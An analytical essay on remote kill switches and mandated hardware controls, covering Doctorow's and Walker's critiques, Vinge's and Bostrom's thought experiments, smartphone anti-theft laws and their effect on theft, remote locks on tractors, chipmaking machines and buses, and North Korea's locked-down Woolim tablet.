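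In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) says the closest anyone can get to a computer that refuses to run certain programs is one that can still run everything but has spyware to intervene. His example is Sony, which put software on six million music CDs that blocked copying and hid itself from the computer's owner. He adds that such hidden software makes computers less secure, because an intruder who hijacks it can also act without the owner finding out.

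Mathematics supports part of the argument, because no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it would ever copy a film. Such a checker could also determine whether any program P ever finishes, by examining a new program that runs P in isolation and then copies a film. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it finishes.

An imperfect checker can still be useful, and a chip can recognise an exact program by its hash. A list of banned hashes is nearly worthless, because changing one byte of a program gets round it. A list of permitted programs works much better. iPhone owners, for example, can choose from an enormous number of apps, but someone else has to approve them. Doctorow knows this, and includes code-signing among the tools he objects to. His claim that nobody can build the machine is therefore too strong if he means one that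 runs a great many approved programs, though it holds for one that also lets people write and run whatever they like.

A chip can also measure and limit quantities such as how many calculations it does or how much data it exchanges with other chips, without determining what the program does. But a climate model may need as much computing as a forbidden AI training run, and the limit would stop both. The pattern of activity might help tell them apart, though an owner who knew which pattern the chip checked for could try to disguise the work.

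The main part of Doctorow's argument does not apply to a switch that stops everything, because such a switch does not have to recognise any program. It only needs to receive a valid command or detect that a licence has expired. The key-holder still has to find out by other means what the machine is doing. Doctorow's warning about intruders applies fully, since anyone who hijacked the mechanism could shut down every machine it controlled.

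Doctorow also argues that determined people always break such locks. The history of copy protection supports his claim, but songs are unusually hard to protect. Anderson reports that Microsoft's engineers worried about "Break Once Run Anywhere", meaning that after one person removes the protection, everybody can have a copy. Cutting open an AI chip to disable its controls affects only that chip, whereas a leaked signing key or a firmware flaw could let people disable the controls on many chips.

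Doctorow was less sure about aircraft and nuclear power stations. He thought they already faced so many inspections that government control of their software might not spread to everyone else's computers.

### What arrived, and who chose it

The chip became standard without a law. Doctorow wrote in 2012 that most computers had one, and Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires it. Microsoft never released most of Palladium. The main part that reached customers was BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk and can use the chip to protect the key.

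Copy protection enforced by the PC's security chip, the use critics had discussed most, largely failed to appear. Film and music companies had found other methods. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" for that purpose and said the versions then in PCs were not dangerous. He took this back in 2022, writing that the newer TPM2 did support remote attestation and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real".

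His evidence came mostly from phones. Google offers app developers a service, now part of its Play Integrity system, that checks whether an Android phone is running an official version of the software. As a result, some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android that people install for better privacy and security. This is close to what Schoen predicted for bank websites in 2003. Google built the check and the banks chose to rely on it. The phone's owner then has to give up either the app or GrapheneOS.

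Remote attestation is so far mostly absent from the web. In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request an attestation of the software on a visitor's computer. Google said the proposal would reduce advertising fraud. EFF's *WEI?* warned that some sites would shut out anyone without an approved browser and operating system, and Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* lists the browser makers Mozilla and Brave among the other critics. Google dropped the plan.

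Google has since returned to the idea on phones. *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026), an article on Doctorow's site Pluralistic, describes an experimental version of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. It uses an app, the phone's camera and its security hardware to attest to an Android device. Doctorow expects this to make it much easier for online services to block people who use modified versions of Android. His forecast is about an experiment, but the banking apps make it plausible.

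Stallman warned in 2002 of "1984-style retroactive erasure". In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had sold the book through Amazon's store did not have the rights. Amazon could do this without attestation because it controlled the Kindle's software. On PCs, Anderson's fears about documents have mostly not come true, and rival word processors still open Word files.

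Windows disk encryption has given the police the access to keys that they failed to get from Clipper. GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* criticised Windows in January 2026 for reporting all its disk-encryption keys to Microsoft, which then cannot refuse to give them to the FBI. "All" is an exaggeration, since an owner can keep the recovery key elsewhere, but Windows uploads it by default on many home computers. This is key escrow, with one company holding the keys instead of Clipper's two agencies. It may have spread without a mandate because Windows users who are locked out can get their keys back, which Clipper's customers could not.

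## Thought experiments about universal control: Walker, Vinge and Bostrom

In *The Digital Imprimatur*, Walker (2003) described a future internet on which nobody could run a program or publish a page without permission. An imprimatur was a licence to print granted by a church or state censor. John Walker, a programmer who had spent most of three years writing a free encrypted internet telephone, thought nearly every control over computers could spread by being useful to the people it controlled, as Windows recovery keys later did.

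The novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a similar system inside every chip, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason why people might one day need something even more intrusive. The Clipper chip and the Hollings bill failed before they reached most people, so anyone examining universal control has to rely partly on thought experiments, which cannot show what will happen.

### Walker: a licence for every page

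Walker wrote most of his essay as a sales pitch, in the language he expected promoters to use, so that readers would see how reasonable each step could sound.

The pitch starts with a certificate for everyone, a digital credential that would require at least as much proof of identity as a passport. The network would refuse any data sent without one. People could then block a spammer for good, and the police could trace a fraudster. The authorities that issued certificates would also hold the private keys in escrow and release them to the police under legal process.

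Each computer would have a certificate too, which its user could not change. A stolen laptop would identify itself as soon as the thief went online, and the owner could have it blocked from the internet.

Every program would carry its publisher's signature, and the computer would check from time to time that the signature was still valid. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw, the publisher could revoke the program's certificate, which would stop the program on every connected machine until the user installed a corrected version. This would have helped against worms, since most of the recent large outbreaks had exploited flaws for which a fix already existed, on tens of millions of computers that nobody had updated. But the same power could be used to stop a program for other reasons, and Walker expected patent holders to ask for revocations.

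The last step covers documents. Someone who had finished a web page about a holiday would click "Sign". A document registry would download the page, compute hashes of the text and pictures, and send back a certificate naming the author. The internet would carry no page without a certificate. Search engines would learn of new pages at once, and authors could easily find out who had copied them. But the registry could examine every page before anyone else saw it, and could keep a copy or compare the page with a list of forbidden material. In what Walker called "un-publishing", a court could order the registry to cancel the certificate, and copies already on people's computers would no longer open once those computers went online.

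By that stage, censorship would need no new equipment. A parliament that would never vote to license the press could build most of a licensing system by approving, or just tolerating, a series of measures against spam, theft and viruses.

Walker admitted that the scheme had a "huge, gaping, ugly hole" because a registry cannot sign a page in advance if the server generates it for each visitor, as with search results. He suggested certifying templates and auditing the companies that used them. The problem has grown since then, because social media sites generate a different feed for every reader. He also assumed that a trusted computer would not start an unapproved operating system. iPhones do block unapproved systems, but the PC's security chip does not.

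Walker expected the overwhelming majority of new computers to have trusted computing by 2010, and the chip for it did spread roughly on that schedule. He also thought the new internet might replace the old one between 2008 and 2015, but it did not. Most websites now have certificates, but these identify the site, and no registry has to approve each page.

### Vinge: a regulator's share of every chip

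Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) listed "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement" as one of four scenarios for the future of computing and referred the audience to Walker's essay. The novel he was then finishing, *Rainbows End* (2006), used the idea and called the system the Secure Hardware Environment.

He explained it at a conference in Washington in 2006. According to Wendy Grossman's report in the Guardian, which Boing Boing quoted at length, the system reserves some bandwidth and a small part of every semiconductor for regulators. Manufacturers build the regulated part into new chips, and people eventually throw the old ones away, so nobody has to confiscate them.

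Vinge spoke of a "great conspiracy against human freedom" that needed no conspirators. He borrowed an image from the novelist Doris Lessing, who observed that barons on opposite sides of a river need not be in league if their interests coincide. Tax collectors and financial investigators want to see payments, police and defence agencies want to find suspects and stop attacks, and copyright owners want to prevent copying. Each has a reason to ask for control over hardware, and the requests add up even if the groups never meet. Vinge also included engineers, who can forget the consequences of a technology when it is interesting enough.

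In the novel, set in 2025, governments have made the system compulsory. The Los Angeles Review of Books quotes a character who credits it with keeping a billion teenagers in check: "Down at the bottom we control all the hardware." The US Department of Homeland Security can monitor any processor and, if necessary, take it over. The world has become safer and has not lost a city for more than five years.

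The system closely restricts ordinary people. Vinge's character Xiu Xiang, an engineer who helped design the system, rides in a self-driving car that will not turn up a road missing from its map. She finally stops the car by drilling through the dashboard with a tool she built in a school workshop.

Powerful people get round the system more easily. Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence officer, has hidden private research on controlling people's minds inside a San Diego laboratory, while the American military's displays show the laboratory as secure. A Japanese colleague's staff impersonate the California Highway Patrol. Rabbit, a hacker for hire who may be an artificial intelligence, operates through genuine certificates. Xiang eventually gets round her own system too, using a home-made gadget to flash a call for help off the haze in the night sky. She remarks that people can turn devices'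 obedience to the law against itself, "especially if the parts don't know the big picture".

Rabbit is vulnerable because most of his certificates trace back to a single authority, run by the bank Credit Suisse. When he breaks into the network of the intelligence officers who hired him, one of them, Günberk Braun, has Credit Suisse revoke its certificates worldwide. Revocation happens thousands of times an hour in this world, but nobody has done it to a top authority before.

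Braun expects a tenth of Europe's trust system to fall into chaos within half an hour. Aircraft and trains stop, and emergency services respond with "varying success". The failures reach people on other continents who did not know they depended on the bank. Rabbit survives for a few more minutes by using other certificates and software that files legal appeals against the revocations. American officials do not know that an ally caused the collapse, and suspect a terrorist attack or a disastrous software failure. As the failures spread through San Diego, a colonel launches weapons, some of them nuclear, towards the city.

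Vinge invented these consequences and made them mild for bystanders, since the aircraft and trains stop without a single accident. The dependence on a shared source of permissions is realistic, though. Rabbit's permissions reached him by billions of unknown paths, so Braun could disarm him only by cutting off everyone whose permissions came from the same source. The Chromecast failure of 2025 was a small real example of one certificate stopping a whole class of devices.

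In his 2005 talk, Vinge said software was unlikely to fail everywhere at once as long as people used many different kinds, but he worried that identical semiconductor parts could be a single point of failure. A component required by law in every chip would be such a part.

### Bostrom: the case for watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) started from the dangers that such a system might prevent. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

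In his main example, Bostrom imagined a different history of physics, in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. A government could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but students would still work out the secret and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. In what he called the optimistic scenario, Bostrom expected many ruined cities, followed by paid informers, police raids and perhaps execution on the spot for people caught with forbidden materials.

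Bostrom's case for surveillance has three premises. First, continued research may at some point make mass destruction easy. Second, among billions of people, some would use the new weapon, whether from hatred, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Third, states today lack the means to stop nearly every such person in time. If all three premises hold, civilisation will very probably be devastated unless states become far better at preventing crimes. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether there is a technology to be discovered that would devastate civilisation by default, but thinks it unreasonable to feel confident that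 there isn't.

Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that have little to do with individual killers. A new weapon might tempt governments to strike first, millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up, as with a much worse form of global warming, or an experiment might go wrong unexpectedly. A camera on every citizen would do little about most of these, and his main remedy for the problems caused by bad incentives is stronger global governance. His argument for watching everyone therefore rests mostly on the possibility that individuals could easily cause mass destruction.

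As an extreme illustration, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers that scan for suspicious activity. When they detect any, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

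The freedom tag is a full hardware mandate, and Bostrom warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that building the system creates a risk of tyranny even if nobody currently intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its operation, and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards might help against one corrupt officer, but they would help much less if a single government controlled all the supposedly independent parties. Clipper's two escrow agencies had the same weakness.

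### Adoption by small steps

Walker and Vinge both thought that universal control could arrive without a dramatic vote. Walker's best evidence was the home router. When families began sharing a broadband connection between several computers, their routers blocked outside connections by default, so a typical user could no longer run a website from home, and hardly anyone noticed. Walker concluded that anyone who predicted a revolt against the next restriction had to explain why people had accepted this one.

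Replacement can also be fast. If owners replaced a fifth of their devices each year, chosen at random, about a third of the old ones would remain after five years and a tenth after ten. People could keep their old machines, but banks and websites could refuse connections from them. Some banking apps already refuse to run on modified Android phones.

The best objection to Walker is one Safford made in reply to Anderson, that a chip that keeps a record is not the same as a chip that forbids something. Each step toward universal control needs its own explanation. People also resist some steps. Walker himself mentions that a public outcry led to an option to disable the serial numbers in Intel's Pentium processors. Google dropped its plan for attestation on the web in 2023.

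So gradual adoption explains well how a mechanism can get into most devices, but it poorly predicts what anyone will do with it. More than twenty years after Walker wrote, democracies still do not require a licence for every web page. To test his larger claim, one would look for cases where installing the mechanism made the next restriction easier to pass, of which the banking apps are a mild example.

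### Do the barons want the same thing?

Vinge's argument from converging interests explains how bad outcomes can occur without bad planners. It fits the history of hardware mandates less well, because the groups involved may all want control over hardware, but they want different kinds. Film studios and many technology companies took opposite sides on the Hollings bill. Police want to read suspects' messages, while the officials who guard against foreign spies have recommended encryption.

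Vinge's own plot shows the difficulty, since the great powers all rely on the Secure Hardware Environment and their intelligence services spend the novel using it to deceive one another. Vinge also saw an economic reason for governments to limit their control. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he thought they would have to preserve at least an illusion of freedom, because people need one to be "happy and creative to make the economy go", and that the illusion might have to come very close to real freedom.

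The argument works better for mechanisms that already exist. The FBI, for example, did not have to persuade anyone to build Microsoft's store of recovery keys. Building a new mechanism costs money and provokes opposition, whereas using an existing one may take only a court order. The evidence to look for is therefore who else asks to use a control after it has been introduced for one purpose, and whether the law lets them.

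### Two mistakes that are hard to undo

Walker feared a worldwide "dark age" that would perpetuate itself, while Bostrom fears an invention that nobody can withdraw. If both are right, society can make a permanent mistake either by building the system or by failing to build it.

Walker's history of radio only partly supports his argument. In 1917 the American government shut down all amateur and commercial stations and banned citizens from possessing a working transmitter or receiver. As he argues, this shows that constitutional protection for speech did not prevent drastic control of a new medium. But the ban ended with the war, so emergency controls can be temporary, at least when courts, elections and newspapers continue to work without the controlled device.

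A control inside every chip would be harder to remove. Parliament could repeal the law in a day, but the circuits would remain until people replaced their devices, which would happen as slowly as the system had spread. People who wanted the repeal would have to organise on devices that the government could monitor or disable. North Korea can already do this to its citizens' phones and tablets.

Waiting for proof of danger is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, in some scenarios the surveillance has to be in place before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. If a mandate took ten years to reach most devices, a government that began after the first attack would be much too late. This is a serious argument for preparing early, though it could justify almost any precaution against a threat that nobody has identified.

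In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's own framework supports this warning, because Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include institutions. A surveillance system that led to permanent tyranny could therefore itself be a black ball.

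### How cheap could catastrophe be?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, though how much the objection matters depends on the weapon.

Suppose that one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction if it were easy to make. In a world of eight billion, that comes to 800 people. If the police had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 800 would be 0.999^800, or about 45 per cent. If each weapon were a bomb that could destroy a city, about one city would be lost on average, which would be terrible, but civilisation would survive. If the weapon were a disease that could kill billions after a single release, the same police force would probably fail to prevent a catastrophe.

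The objection is therefore strong against the glass-and-battery bomb, which devastates civilisation only if hundreds of people use it. If only eight people in the world were willing, that would be too few for Bostrom's conclusion to follow for the bomb, but it might be enough for the disease. He notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some groups are willing. However, a group that wants to destroy an enemy's city may not want to release a disease that would kill its own members.

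The same reply questions whether technological progress has to continue. Bostrom answers that stopping all of it would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. His answer is persuasive about technology in general, but he also supports restricting some areas, so the dispute is over whether people can recognise the dangerous ones in time. Useful evidence would include how quickly the cost and skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen are falling, and whether vaccines and other defences are improving as fast.

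The premise about human motives also applies to the people who run the surveillance. Very few officials would want to end civilisation, but ambition or political conviction would lead some of them to misuse a system that watches everyone. In the novel, Vaz thinks he is protecting the world. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he has decided that peace requires controlling people's minds as well as their hardware.

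A mandate on computer chips would also do little to prevent Bostrom's central example. A chip that reports its location and software cannot detect someone assembling a bomb from glass and metal at home, which is why his thought experiment relies on cameras worn around people's necks. Controlling chips helps only if the dangerous work requires a chip that somebody can regulate.

Where that is true, regulators may not need to watch everyone. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. He acknowledges that this would not protect against every black ball, but it would limit surveillance to those companies and their customers. A government that abused this system would control the supply of DNA rather than everybody's telephone.

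## Remote switches in use: stolen phones, looted tractors and chipmaking machines

Walker imagined an internet in which the owner of a stolen laptop could have it blocked as soon as the thief went online. Minnesota and California made a similar feature compulsory for smartphones in 2014. Americans had reported 3.1 million smartphone thefts in 2013, nearly double the 2012 figure, according to Consumer Reports estimates quoted by MacSurfer.

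Minnesota acted first, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* requires smartphones made from July 2015 to come with an anti-theft function or be able to download one free. The act also restricts resale by requiring dealers in used phones to record the seller's identity document, film the seller's face and pay by posted cheque or electronic transfer instead of cash.

### What California requires

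California's law, SB 962, requires more of the phone itself. Under the California Legislature's *2017 California Code* (2017), the switch must be able to stop an unauthorised person from making calls, sending texts, browsing or using apps. Emergency calls are exempt, so a locked phone can still dial 911. The lock must keep working after a factory reset or a return to an older operating system, and the owner must be able to undo it after getting the phone back. Makers may build the switch in hardware, software or both. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without the switch risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

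California's statute requires a phone to prompt its owner to enable the lock during set-up, but the owner can decline or turn it off later. Fortune (2014) slightly overstated this when it described California as the first state to require the lock to be on by default.

Apple had introduced its version, Activation Lock, in September 2013, before either law. When an owner turns on the feature for finding a lost iPhone, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's account. A thief who erases the phone has to activate it again through Apple's servers, which won't activate it until someone enters the owner's account name and password.

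Once an iPhone has been erased, its lock is fail-closed, meaning the phone stays locked by default. In September 2026 London police waded into a pond after a suspect and pulled out six phones wrapped in foil, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Foil blocks tracking and remote commands, but it doesn't help anyone set up an erased iPhone.

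The owner decides when to use this switch, but Apple operates it. Apple records which account each phone belongs to, and can remove the lock for customers who have forgotten their password and can prove they bought the phone. The owner's control therefore depends on Apple continuing to follow the owner's instructions.

EFF (2014) opposed SB 962 but agreed that anti-theft tools could play an important role. It argued, among other objections, that a law was unnecessary because the tools already existed.

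### When the state may cut off a phone

Californians had reason to worry about officials using such a switch, because in August 2011 the Bay Area's rail operator, BART, had turned off mobile service in its San Francisco stations to hinder a protest about a police shooting. The legislature later restricted such shutdowns, and SB 962 applied those restrictions to any government request to interrupt service using the anti-theft mechanism.

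The California Legislature's *Government interruption of communications* (2017) replaced the restrictions with a fuller set. Officials normally need a court order before cutting off service to prevent crime or protect the public. The judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger would follow without the shutdown. The shutdown must also be narrow and leave people with ample other ways to communicate.

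If someone's life is in immediate danger and there is no time to go to court, officials can cut off service before getting an order. They must then apply for one within six hours if possible, and within 24 at the latest. Police can also cut off a hostage-taker's phone. The judge may decide without hearing the customer. But officials must notify the customer if they know who it is, and the customer can ask a court to restore the service.

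These rules are much stricter than those for Clipper's escrow agencies, but they bind only state and local bodies, not the federal government. They also concern communication services, and it is unclear whether they cover a command that locks one handset without affecting the network. The 2017 act did not resolve this, and it repealed the section that SB 962 refers to without updating the reference.

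### Did the lock reduce theft?

A model by the economists Galiani and Jaitman implies that making a good less durable once someone steals it is likely to raise welfare. It is harder to establish whether thieves behave as the model predicts.

In February 2015 the New York attorney general, the San Francisco district attorney and the mayor of London jointly announced large falls in smartphone theft, based on police data. All three had campaigned for the switch. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reported these changes over roughly a year:

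| City | iPhone thefts | All smartphone thefts | All thefts and robberies |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | down 40% | down 27% | down 22% |
| New York | down 25% | down 16% | not given |
| London | not given | down 40% | not given |

The San Francisco figures are the most useful because they include other crimes. If iPhone thefts had fallen only as fast as theft and robbery in general, there would have been 78 for every 100 the year before. There were 60, about 23 per cent fewer than expected. Thefts of all smartphones fell to 73 for every 100, only 6 per cent below the expected 78.

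Some thieves may have switched to other phones. Earlier San Francisco police data, reported in *No phone thieves dont prefer samsung to apple* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014), showed thefts of Apple phones down 38 per cent and thefts of Samsung phones up 12 per cent, though Samsung's growing popularity could explain part of the increase. If thieves did switch, the lock made them avoid iPhones but didn't reduce theft much overall, which is a decent argument for requiring it in every phone.

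Smartphone crime trends also varied by city in the six months after Apple introduced its lock. Smartphone crime fell in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco, but the number of stolen iPhones in Seattle rose by 32 per cent, according to Wall Street Journal data summarised in Priezkalns's *Smartphone ‘Kill Switch’ Is No Cure for Crime*.

These figures are evidence about a lock that Apple introduced voluntarily, though under political pressure. According to PYMNTS, they come largely from before Apple turned the lock on by default in September 2014. They cannot show that the laws worked, because the laws covered only phones made from July 2015 onward.

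San Francisco's smartphone robberies fell another 22 per cent between 2015 and 2016, to half their 2013 level, and SFist (2017) gave the law much of the credit. But by then Google and Microsoft had promised their own switches and the wireless industry had made a voluntary commitment. A comparison with states that had no such law would not show how much the law helped, because manufacturers were unlikely to make a separate phone for California. The lock probably reduced iPhone theft in San Francisco, but it is unclear how much the mandate added.

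### A decade of locks in London

London's fall did not last. The city recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, more than ten years after Apple introduced its lock.

*Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* describes what happened to 4,177 stolen iPhones. Seventy per cent had the lock enabled and 84 per cent later connected to Apple's network, so at least 54 per cent did both. Four-fifths of the phones that reconnected did so abroad, most often in Algeria and then China, so someone evidently thought they were worth exporting. Connecting does not prove that anyone got past the lock, since a failed attempt to activate a phone also contacts Apple.

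Dealers can still sell a locked phone's screen, battery and other parts. Thieves can also trick or threaten the owner into giving up the password, and early data from the London force suggest that this is becoming more common as phone security improves.

The criminologist Graham Farrell had predicted this sort of trouble. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, Farrell (2015) recounts that phone networks had been able to refuse service to stolen handsets for about twenty years by sharing lists of their serial numbers. Thieves changed the numbers or sold the phones in countries whose networks did not check the lists. Farrell expected a reversible kill switch to run into similar problems, because thieves might find a way to reverse it too.

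In 2026 Apple made it harder for thieves to reset a stolen iPhone or change its security settings (Malwarebytes, *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves*, 2026). Apple and the London police also began sharing the identifiers of stolen phones. Thefts and robberies from January to August fell to 39,793, from 49,136 in the same months of 2025. Police were also making hundreds of arrests and raiding shops, so it is unclear from these numbers how much of the fall was due to Apple.

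The Metropolitan Police still wants a mandate. In *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, it asks the government to prepare minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in the UK effectively unusable. It also cites a poll in which 83 per cent of people supported permanently blocking stolen smartphones. A permanent block would answer Farrell's worry, but owners could not use a phone they had recovered or one that was listed by mistake. California's lawmakers avoided this by requiring that the owner be able to undo the lock.

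### Harvesters in Chechnya

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported on 1 May that they had taken 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million. The machines' GPS equipment showed that some had gone to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

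The account relied mainly on a local businessman whom CNN did not name. If he was right, a remote switch was used in a war and denied the looters working harvesters at least for a time. It is less clear whether the lock held, since the businessman thought the thieves had found people in Russia to bypass it. He also pointed out that the machines would be worth something as spare parts.

In this case the lock served the rightful holder of the machines, the dealer they were stolen from. But it depended on a remote connection that the manufacturer had designed. Doctorow argued soon afterwards that anyone who could stop a looter's harvester could also stop a farmer's, including an intruder who broke into Deere's systems. No one is known to have done this on a large scale. Deere does use software to control who can repair its machines, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the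 company over it. That is a milder power than a shutdown, but it may also leave a farmer without a working harvester at harvest time.

### A reported shut-off for Taiwan's chip plants

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's AI chips, is the largest customer.

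In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML could reportedly shut them down remotely, as part of the regular servicing and updates they need, and had reassured the Dutch government about this ability. American officials had asked what would happen to the machines in a war. Both companies declined to comment.

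Nobody has demonstrated the shut-off in public. It is unclear whether an engineer could reverse it, or whether it would work if the invaders cut the plant's connections first. Even then, the plants might not run for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depended on constant contact with suppliers abroad. If he was right, a remote switch would mainly make the plants stop sooner. It might help deter an invasion aimed at capturing them, but would probably do little to deter one launched for other reasons.

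The report also did not specify who has to agree to a shutdown. A switch that works only with TSMC's consent protects the company's property from an invader. But if ASML can act alone, a foreign company could halt much of Taiwan's most important industry, and ASML answers to the Dutch government, which has already restricted its exports under American pressure. TSMC may accept this while the Netherlands and the United States are friendly to Taiwan.

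### Buses inside a mountain

Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, had less confidence in its supplier's government. In 2025 it took two electric buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese bus could receive software updates over the air, but the Dutch bus could not. The Chinese bus's manufacturer, Yutong, had access to the system controlling the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, and used this access for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

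Ruter established that a route to the controls existed. It did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, or that the testers had done so. Some press reports went further, including Fortune (2025), which wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Still, if Yutong can install new software in the system that controls the power, it would probably need to do little more to stop a bus. About 850 Yutong buses were running in Norway, according to EVMagz.

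The testers also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's provider fixed them. This suggests that an outsider might have been able to misuse the connection without help from Yutong or the Chinese government, though Ruter did not say what an intruder could have done with the flaws.

Even a careful test can leave basic facts unsettled. Ruter first said that the buses' cameras had no internet connection. Its *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says that they do send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators, using equipment added later.

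Ruter now monitors and delays signals sent to the buses so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. Denmark's largest transit company, Movia, is also tightening its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen (2026) in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*.

### Who can give the order, and who can refuse it

An owner has little reason to disable a working phone that nobody has stolen. Someone else can still misuse the owner's switch, for instance an abusive partner who learns the password and locks the owner out, but each misuse affects one phone. NVIDIA argues that phone locks are no model for AI chips because the user controls a phone's lock.

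A manufacturer can use its remote switch on every machine it has sold. In peacetime it has a strong commercial reason not to shut them all down, because customers would buy their next buses or tractors from a competitor whose machines kept running. That deterrent is much weaker for less noticeable uses, such as steering repairs to the manufacturer's own dealers, because customers may tolerate them.

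Fear of losing sales also restrains a maker least where a foreign government can give it orders. A government at war might willingly give up a bus company's future exports to stop the buses in an enemy capital on the day they were needed for an evacuation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so Yutong could find it hard to refuse such an order. The same reasoning applies to other countries, and Chinese officials have similar suspicions about NVIDIA's chips.

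The buyer's best protection is being able to disconnect the machine from the outside world and keep using it. Ruter could do this fairly easily because the Yutong bus had only one link between its critical systems and the outside. Disconnecting a machine may delay security fixes, however. TSMC could not cut ASML off for long, because ASML's machines need regular help from the company. According to Ruter, buses will also become harder to isolate as they gain driver-assistance systems and more of their parts depend on one another.

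## North Korea's tablets and phones

North Korea's government controls what reaches its citizens' phones and tablets. It has also altered the devices themselves, so owners can't escape its control by going offline. This is probably the closest any country has come to what Walker and Vinge imagined. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes it as "perhaps the most complete national digital censorship and surveillance system" in existence.

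The phones connect only to a closed national network of approved services. According to *The Big Expansion of North Korea's Cellular Sector* (2026), an article in the Washington publication 38 North, at least 24 domestic brands sell smartphones, and the country has 6.35 million mobile subscriptions for about 26 million people.

The most detailed public account of the controls concerns a tablet called Woolim, or Ullim. Grunow, Schiess and Lubetzki (2016), of the German security company ERNW, presented their analysis of it at a hackers' congress in Hamburg.

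### How the Woolim works

The Woolim began as an ordinary Chinese tablet, the Hoozo Z100. Similar tablets cost about €180 to €260 online, according to *Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017). The North Korean version differs in four main ways.

The tablet has no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth hardware. An owner needs a plug-in adapter to reach even the national network, which gives the government another way to decide who gets online. The researchers' write-up, Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016), adds that the government controls every authority whose certificates the tablet accepts for encrypted websites, so officials can easily intercept and read that traffic.

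A background program called Red Flag checks whether anyone has altered the core system. Grunow explained in 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) that the program reboots the tablet if someone replaces a core file to get round a restriction.

The tablet also blocks most files from elsewhere, because a file needs one of two digital signatures to open. The government creates NATISIGN signatures with its private key, and the tablet adds SELFSIGN signatures to photographs and documents that its owner creates on it. A film from abroad has neither signature. A photograph from a friend's Woolim won't open either, because its SELFSIGN signature contains the encrypted identity of the friend's tablet. An official could also use that identity to trace a file to its source. The owner can install only apps that have the government's signature and are on a list of approved programs, which includes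 the game Angry Birds.

Red Flag takes a screenshot whenever the owner opens an app, and records which web pages the owner visits. A second program, Trace Viewer, lets the owner see this record but not delete it. Seeing the record reminds owners that an official could check it, though a hidden log might catch more people.

Red Star, North Korea's earlier operating system for personal computers, relied more on tracing. It added the computer's identifier to media files, so someone who obtained a copy could work out which computers it had passed through. The Woolim's signatures go further by stopping files from spreading between tablets.

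### How little of this is hardware

Leaving out the radios is the only one of these controls that changes the hardware. The check for altered files, the signature check and the screenshots run as software on a standard Chinese processor. The published accounts do not describe a North Korean chip, or any of these controls in the firmware that starts the tablet. The Woolim keeps the government's public key in a file, whereas Apple builds its public key into the iPhone's processor.

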